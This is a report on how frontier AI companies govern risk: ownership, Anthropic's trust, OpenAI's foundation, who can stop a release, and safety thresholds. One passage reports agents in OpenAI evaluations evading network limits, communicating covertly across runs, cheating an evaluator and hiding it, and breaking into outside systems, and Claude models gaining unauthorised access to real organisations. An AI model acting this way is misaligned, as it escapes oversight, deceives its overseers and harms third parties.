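# How Frontier AI Developers Govern Risk and Why They Make Long-Term Bets

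## Frontier AI developers and the risks they decide to take

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, have the chips, staff and money to do it. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps using websites, files and other software. The same abilities could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon, and a model might also cause serious damage without anyone asking it to.

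A risk decision is a choice to train, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model that might cause serious harm. The developer usually makes this choice itself, under rules it wrote, but the harm could fall on people who have no connection with the company.

### The developers

Two of the best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The other developers are ordinary companies or parts of them.

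| Developer | Owner | Legal form | Status in late 2026 | Main source of funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation (in control), Microsoft, staff, other investors | Public benefit corporation | Private, with a listing planned for 2027 | Private share sales, then customers |
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, public shareholders, business partners | Public benefit corporation | Public since November 2026 | Share sales, then customers |
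| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Unit of an ordinary corporation | Public parent | Alphabet's profits, largely from advertising |
| Meta | Public shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most votes | Ordinary corporation | Public | Advertising |
| xAI | SpaceX, with Elon Musk holding most votes | Part of an ordinary corporation | Public parent since June 2026 | SpaceX's share sale and other businesses |
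| Microsoft | Public shareholders | Ordinary corporation | Public | Software and cloud computing |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Ordinary company | Public | Online commerce and cloud computing |
| DeepSeek | Its founder and associates | Ordinary company | Private | At the outset, the founder's hedge fund |

Anthropic (2026) reported raising about $91.6 billion before fees from its share offering. It sold another $26 billion of shares to seven companies that make chips or sell computing capacity. Two of them, Google and Microsoft, also train models that compete with Anthropic's.

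OpenAI secured $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). In June it filed confidentially to go public but said it might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In October 2025, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Later share sales will have changed those figures.

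xAI had billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue when Musk's rocket company SpaceX took it over in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Four months later SpaceX raised $75 billion on the stock market. Musk went into that listing with 85.1% of the votes, by the count in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

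Outsiders can find out much more about some companies than others. Anthropic filed a prospectus of about 240,000 words. OpenAI's full results are not public, and leaked figures often use non-standard measures, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). A shareholder group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had left key details of the xAI deal out of its filing, including the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). DeepSeek publishes no accounts. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft publish audited accounts, but these include the costs of their AI laboratories in much larger totals.

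### Where in a model's life the risk comes in

Public debate tends to focus on a model's release, but by then the developer has already made many of the choices that matter. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions include which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

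Developers first take on risk when they decide to start a training run. A large run uses many chips for weeks or months, and nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until it exists. A developer that starts a run accepts that uncertainty and the chance that someone will steal the model. Starting also makes the developer more likely to release the model later, since an unreleased model earns nothing.

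Developers then use the model for their own coding and research, often well before any customer sees it. The model may get access to the company's own systems and help build its successor, a risk that is easy to overlook because no sale takes place. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the company's prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, is the core of the business plan. He thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, a good part of what investors are paying for happens inside the company, where an unnoticed fault could carry over into later models.

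A developer can expose outsiders to harm just by testing its models, without offering them anything. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount from a UN panel's brief, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents made a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its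 own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

Releasing a model extends its risks to anyone with an account. The developer decides who gets access, which functions they can use and what safeguards apply, usually under a published safety policy. It is not always clear who makes the final decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in Anthropic's prospectus.

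Some developers go further and publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all done this. Researchers can then study the model directly, and users no longer depend on the developer's prices or goodwill. But the developer loses the control it has over a model that runs only on its own servers, where it can add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off. People who have downloaded the weights can keep their copies even if the developer later withdraws the model, and can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

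Finally, a company that keeps a model in service is making a decision about risk, even if it never formally discusses the choice. The risks can change after release as users find new uses for the model and attackers find new ways to exploit it. xAI faced growing scrutiny from regulators after its chatbot spread sexualized images. Agents may also keep carrying out instructions long after the people who gave them have moved on to other things. Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive the longer customers have built their work around it.

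### Harm that the company does not pay for

External harm is damage to people outside the company that doesn't affect its profits. Some damage to outsiders does end up costing the company money. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats failures of autonomous agents as an ordinary operational risk, which could affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers. A company that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to prevent the damage that would cost it money, but no reason to prevent the rest.

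Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes this point about Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). About 30% of the prospectus deals with risk, including catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, but Chakravorti objects that it treats such harms only as possible losses to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else, and offers a register of 103 AI risks as a starting point. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. Anthropic caused neither case, so they illustrate a kind of harm but are little evidence of how much of it the company causes. A prospectus also exists to inform investors, so leaving out other people's losses doesn't prove that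 the directors ignore them, although no equivalent document exists for the public.

A company's view of acceptable risk can differ greatly from society's. Let *B* be the company's profit from a release, *p* the probability of a disaster, *D* the total damage, *L* the part of that damage the company's owners would bear, and *G* the gain to customers and everyone else. On profit alone, the company should release when *B* > *pL*. The release is worthwhile for society when *B* + *G* > *pD*.

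Suppose the release would earn $2 billion and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. But under limited liability, owners can lose no more than they invested. If the whole company is worth $1 trillion, the owners' expected loss is at most $1 billion, and the release looks like a good deal for them. It is a good deal for society only if *G* is above $8 billion.

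Customers often gain more than they pay, so a company that looks only at its own revenue could be too slow to release a model that speeds up medical research. External effects can therefore push a developer towards too much caution as well as too little. The worry about too little caution applies specifically to very large disasters, where *D* keeps growing after *L* has reached its maximum.

Nobody can measure *p* well. The developer makes its own estimate from tests that outsiders may not see, while it stands to earn *B*. When several developers judge separately, the one with the lowest estimate of *p* is likely to move first.

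Extinction fits this scheme badly. Shareholders would die along with everyone else, so the harm isn't strictly external, but each would bear only a tiny share of it, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet against the stock. Two months before Anthropic's listing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would handle such a risk in the offering documents. According to Mowshowitz, the documents mentioned it briefly.

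### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, which limits how far they can count harm to outsiders. But judges there seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and without a conflict of interest, so a board has a good deal of discretion. It can turn down a profitable release if it believes that a disaster would hurt the company in the long run. Its legal position is weaker if it says openly that it is giving up shareholders' money for the sake of outsiders.

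A public benefit corporation removes that obstacle. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, says directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law doesn't rank these three interests. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it.

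Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. At OpenAI, which is still private, 2% would be worth about $17 billion at the March valuation. The people whose safety is at stake have no claim of their own, and the stockholders who could sue have a financial interest in the company's success. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, and Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

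The legal form thus allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Anthropic has added a trust, and OpenAI a foundation, to protect the company's mission, each with power over the company's board.

### Bets that run for years

Developers also take risks through long-horizon bets, which are spending commitments made years ahead that pay off only if AI capability and demand grow as hoped. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Covering them would take about twelve years of revenue at that quarter's pace. The company is counting on revenue to keep growing, after a 45% increase that quarter.

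Financial risk is the risk that such a bet fails, and investors accept it by contract. They can read the prospectus, negotiate the price, diversify and sell their shares, and they can lose no more than they invested. Safety risk is the risk that a model injures people or damages their property. Most of the people exposed to it have signed no contract accepting it and will receive no share of the profits.

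The two kinds of risk are connected because financial risk can change how much a safety delay costs. Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing reported by Axios. If the rent is due whether or not Anthropic uses the chips, delaying a new model by three months means paying $3.75 billion on that contract while the model earns nothing. Older models would still earn revenue during the delay, which would reduce its cost but not eliminate it. Each new commitment raises that cost.

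Fundraising also creates pressure. According to press reports that Forlini cites, OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue about 20% below its internal expectations, partly because its latest model was poorly received. OpenAI had meanwhile cut its target valuation and the amount it was seeking in a new funding round. A chief executive in that position might read an ambiguous test result generously. At the extreme, the owners of a company close to ruin have little left to lose from a risky release, because they keep the gain if it works, while creditors and the public take most of the loss if it fails.

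Rosenbacke and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that investors have bet on speed and so will not let the companies slow down. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before the listing, and a source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion. A company with reserves like these can afford to delay a model for some months if its directors want to. Whether they would has to be judged from their conduct, not from the size of the commitments.

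### How outsiders can study these decisions

Corporate documents show who formally holds a power, but not whether that person would use it. Safety policies are promises that companies write themselves and can change. Financial filings carry legal penalties for false statements, but companies prepare them for investors, not the public. Economic models can show how competition might push a careful developer to rush, but they rely on assumptions that nobody has measured. Legal analysts of liability and insurance have few court rulings on AI disasters to work from. In experiments that simulate races, players have far less at stake than a real board. Researchers who check companies' conduct against their promises depend largely on what the companies disclose. There are few case histories, and the dramatic ones get most of the attention. Staff, executives and critics often know a great deal, but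 many have something to gain or defend. There is little record of government action where officials and companies deal with each other confidentially.

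## Corporate documents that say who can stop a release

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system even if the chief executive disagrees. It is stronger than the ability to advise against a release, which safety staff have at almost any developer. Company law gives stop authority first to the board of directors, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and indirectly to whoever elects the board. At most AI developers, a founder or a parent company elects the board. Anthropic has instead given much of this power to a trust, and OpenAI to a foundation. Both bodies are meant to protect the company's mission and resist financial pressure.

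Outsiders knew little about the trust that helps govern Anthropic until October 26, 2026, when the company filed its prospectus with the trust agreement and a proposed new charter as exhibits. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, said the trust could fill board seats and block important decisions under undisclosed rules. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) had analyzed the charter then in force but could only presume that a large majority of shareholders could somehow dissolve the trust.

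### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Two of them consist of a single share each.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | Together, 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
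| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is responsible for guarding Anthropic's mission. It has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and one seat was vacant at the time of the offering. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

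The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires a committee of independent directors for this work, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The notice gives management a chance to object before the trustees vote, but not the power to veto an appointment.

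The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, with an extra approval requirement for one of the seats. Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, but the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Their power to stop a release is therefore mostly indirect, because they choose directors who could stop it.

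The founders elect the other three directors through the Class F share, and they also decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. Anthropic can't dilute the share's 50.1% of the general vote by issuing more stock. A majority of the founders who remain in the holding company decides how to vote the share, and if they can't agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. A majority today is four founders, but if only three remained, two people could control most of the general vote, however few ordinary shares they owned.

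Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of Anthropic but have no general vote. Some suppliers have contractual rights that affect when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A supplier could in theory use these rights as leverage, but Zinner notes that their existence isn't evidence that any supplier has done so.

The trust's position is less secure than its board majority suggests. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, employees are a check on the founders, who can't overrule it without them. Anthropic planned for a similar override when it introduced the trust in 2023, saying that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

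An override is sensible because trustees might be incompetent and shareholders don't elect them. But trustees who block a popular release would have to consider whether the founders and staff might unite against them. Employees would be a weak check if they sided with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did with their chief executive in November 2023.

The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors, but slowly, because the board would split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this arrangement against hostile takeovers. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its board majority and no longer face a founders' bloc. Even if someone uncommitted to the mission obtained that share, directors would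 still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that stage, but says it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers give that description some support. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust, yet none of the four built their reputation in that field. They can hire experts or ask Anthropic's researchers, but in a technical dispute they would have to decide whom to believe.

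Trustees might also break their own rules. The trust agreement gives voting trustees, the company and the founders' holding company separate rights to enforce it. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a much higher barrier for outside investors. To sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and must keep at least 10% throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

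*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that values the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion, so a qualifying stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The $2 million of stock that is enough to sue over the directors' public-benefit duty would be far too little. Members of the public can't enforce the trust agreement.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

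OpenAI's mission guardian is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. It held 26% of the commercial company in October 2025, but its control doesn't depend on the size of that stake, because it can appoint and remove every director. Anthropic's trust elects four of that company's seven directors.

State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so OpenAI negotiated with California's attorney general before it restructured. Their memorandum of understanding, signed in October 2025, confirmed the foundation's power over the board and gave explicit authority to the Safety and Security Committee, a group within the nonprofit. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

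Delaware's attorney general also obtained a requirement that directors of OpenAI's commercial company consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to weigh those interests even when deciding whether a model is safe. An OpenAI director who votes to delay a release on safety grounds therefore has a simpler legal position than an Anthropic director who does the same.

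Under OpenAI's arrangement, an attorney general can also investigate and go to court if they believe the foundation has neglected its charitable purpose. Anthropic's trust agreement gives no comparable power to anyone who represents the public.

The foundation and the company are separate legal entities, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. If the foundation wanted to dismiss that board over a reckless release, some of its directors would be voting to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

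The foundation has a financial interest too. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion. That money is for charitable work, so board members wouldn't receive it, but halting a release could still shrink the foundation's endowment. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict because it has no claim on profits.

OpenAI has partly addressed the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Kolter researches machine learning and Christiano researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), so they are better equipped than most directors to question a technical safety case.

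### Control at the other developers

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no comparable guardian. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, has about 60% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has even more control, with about 85% of the company's votes at its listing.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes, but Sundar Pichai runs the company. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads, spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year without granting it. Hassabis therefore has no legal right to stop a release that the parent company insists on.

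At Alibaba, a self-selecting group called the Alibaba Partnership can nominate most of the board. This formally resembles Anthropic's arrangement, but the partners are mainly senior managers who own shares, and the group exists to preserve their influence and the company's culture. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company, which has published nothing comparable to Anthropic's charter. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its large investors could in principle vote out a board they thought too reckless or too cautious.

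### One disputed release under each structure

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model next week, but the safety staff think it is too dangerous.

At Anthropic, the dispute would begin under the company's safety policy, which gives the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, which is that the model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose. The trustees could then block the release by withholding approval.

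Otherwise, the safety staff would need the board to stop a release, and nothing seems to guarantee that the question would reach it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas who discussed the prospectus with Stokel-Walker, couldn't recall an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such decisions. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, Novartis's chief executive, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Sharma describes the committee's job as helping to oversee model safety and security, which is less than the power to veto a release.

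With all seven seats filled, four directors could order a halt. If the three directors elected by the founders supported the chief executive, all four trust-elected directors would have to vote against him. In early October the trust had no majority because one of its four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to loops. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so three trust-elected directors could have voted against a release and still lost to Dario Amodei and two allies. Anthropic has since replaced that charter.

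If a trust-elected director refused to stop the release, the trustees could replace that director. A majority vote would presumably be enough, as it is for choosing new trustees. But the trustees would need to find someone suitable and meet any approval requirement for the seat, and the company could release the model before they finished. They might also not hear about the dispute in time. The charter in force in early October required the company to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but it did not mention ordinary releases among them.

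If the trust's directors halted the release, Amodei could also try to overrule the trust. He would need at least three of the other six founders to direct the Class F share, and then enough employees to join them. Sharma asks how a disagreement between management, the board and the trust would be resolved, and that may depend on whether enough founders and employees would side with Amodei. The safety staff would have no special role in that coalition. Class E shares would give them the same kind of vote as their colleagues on a limited set of matters, and no general right to vote on releases.

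OpenAI's safety staff have a shorter route to stopping a release. An internal group advises on the risks, and then Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision without waiting for the commercial board. This would presumably take only a majority of the committee, which is a handful of people. If management ignored the committee, the foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman.

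That route could fail in several ways. Safety staff may be reluctant to go over the chief executive's head, and the committee can't respond to an objection it never hears. A nonprofit's board ordinarily chooses its committees' members, so foundation directors who also sit on the commercial board could probably change this committee's membership. The committee's power to halt applies to releases, not to internal work such as the evaluations in which OpenAI's agents broke into other systems. Its power to require changes in safety procedures might cover such work, but it would have to know about the danger first.

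At Meta and SpaceX, staff would have little formal recourse. A majority of the board could tell Zuckerberg or Musk to wait, but each has enough votes to replace the directors. The board might still persuade either man to wait, or directors might threaten to resign publicly. Shareholders could sue afterwards, but only over harm to the company.

Alphabet's safety staff could at least appeal to someone above the chief executive. The board could overrule Pichai, and Page and Brin could jointly replace a board that failed to act. But no published mission obliges any of them to put public safety first, and both founders would lose money if a delay hurt the share price.

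These comparisons only modestly favour the two companies with guardians. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people who don't work for the chief executive can stop a release without the consent of the largest investors, whereas at Meta and SpaceX the chief executive can in effect overrule everyone. But Anthropic's structure works smoothly only if four directors act together, and OpenAI's relies on a committee drawn from a board that shares members with the company's own board.

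### Can anyone trust the guardians?

Fried and Reiter, who write on corporate law, warn of "Ben & Jerry's risk" and argue that self-appointed guardians can fail both investors and the mission.

The name refers to Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let an independent board, which largely chose its own successors, oversee the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Several US state pension funds sold Unilever investments in response. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, and the independent board sued Unilever. The dispute cost investors money, but the local company continued the sales.

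Anthropic's trustees have much more power than that board had, because they choose most of the directors of the whole company. They own no stake, so they would lose nothing if a bad decision cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars. They could also do too little. A trustee who never reads a safety report can stay in office indefinitely if the other trustees keep renewing the appointment, and outsiders have no vote.

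Choosing trustees from within also tends to preserve the group's original outlook, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier thinks this could help preserve Anthropic's mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He calls the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares does little to protect independence if trustees can hope for well-paid jobs at the company they oversee. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before joining the company would deal with much of that problem.

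The case for guardians is that someone has to make the final decision on a release, and most of the other candidates profit from it. Limited liability gives shareholders a reason to accept risks that are bad for everyone else. Chief executives often own a lot of stock and have tied their reputations to growth. A trustee without shares has less reason to accept those risks.

Guardians can also make a founder's promise last longer. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders say they want to keep the option of moving more slowly to make their systems safer, even if that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Vonk reports that they cite a model they first held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. The trust is supposed to remain in place even if the founders change their minds, fall out or die.

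The prospectus also warned investors that their Class A shares would not usually let them change the result of a vote. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to price the shares above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Some evidence suggests that investors can do well with little say. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This may only mean that investors accept weak voting rights from companies they already expect to do well. The figures may also not apply to Anthropic, because its trustees own no stock, while founders with extra votes usually own a lot.

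Fried and Reiter's objection is therefore more worrying for the mission than for the investors, who could refuse the terms. Outsiders whom a model might harm have no way to replace a negligent trustee. Letting shareholders elect the trustees would make the trustees accountable to the people whose financial pressure they are meant to resist. A better remedy might be an outside enforcer, such as the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's foundation, or a requirement that the trustees publish their decisions and reasons.

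### How little the texts reveal about use

A charter shows whose votes count, but not how those people will vote or whether their decision will last. OpenAI's directors had clear authority to dismiss Altman in 2023 and used it. Staff and investors had no formal vote, but they pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The trust's known record consists mostly of appointments. It put Narasimhan on Anthropic's board in April 2026, but it left Kreps's seat empty for months while the company prepared to go public. The trustees would presumably have filled the seat faster if they had expected to need their majority soon, although finding a qualified director without conflicts of interest can take time. They also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every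 year. The commentary lets them speak publicly, but it can't replace independent minutes because the company publishes the report.

A guardian might never have blocked a release because it isn't paying attention, because the company has given it no cause to act, or because executives drop plans they expect it to reject. In the last case, the power works without anyone using it. Aprill complains that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell these situations apart.

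Sharma suggests rules that would make a guardian's power easier to test. A company should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record their name and reasons before the release. The finance chief should also work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills and obligations to customers, so that the board knows whether the company could afford one.

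## Company safety policies and the release process

A safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for judging how dangerous a model is and deciding what to do about it. Most policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal with catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and leave everyday harms to other rules.

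| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone he designates | A corporate governance body |
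| If a rival has weaker safeguards | Keeps its own minimum, with no general promise to wait | May lower its requirements, under conditions | May make its own safeguards depend on what others do |

### Testing the model

A release decision starts with tests of what the model can do. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, whose members play the attacker, examines how much each new model could help with cyberattacks. Sharma notes from the prospectus that the company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, unlike OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, so the company seems to have relied on case-by-case judgment when it held back a model because of its cyber capabilities.

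Outsiders sometimes test a model too. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested it for ten business days on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR tried to determine whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

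A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule it out, because someone with better prompts or tools might get the model to do what it failed to do in the test.

### Comparing the results with a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches a higher threshold, for new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. The other two cover AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it and AI that dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, including AI.

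Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. Since October 2024 its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious. Such an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a test score. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that this took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

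Under the current policy, Anthropic meets that threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The doubling refers to progress, not to researchers' productivity. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

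OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is harder to reach. Under its April 2025 framework, a model meets the threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Anthropic has already faced a borderline case. In August 2026 it reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the confidential report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had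 not crossed the threshold by July 15.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. Both judgments can be right because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Counting expected doublings makes sense when evidence of faster progress arrives late, but outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen.

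Anthropic had also revised the definition in April and July. The July revision specifies that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools have made it much faster than it would be without them. The revision is defensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and the company published it, but Anthropic was changing the definition while it was getting close to the threshold.

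### Choosing safeguards

Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could help people make known weapons. These include filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways around the filters) and protects the model's weights against theft.

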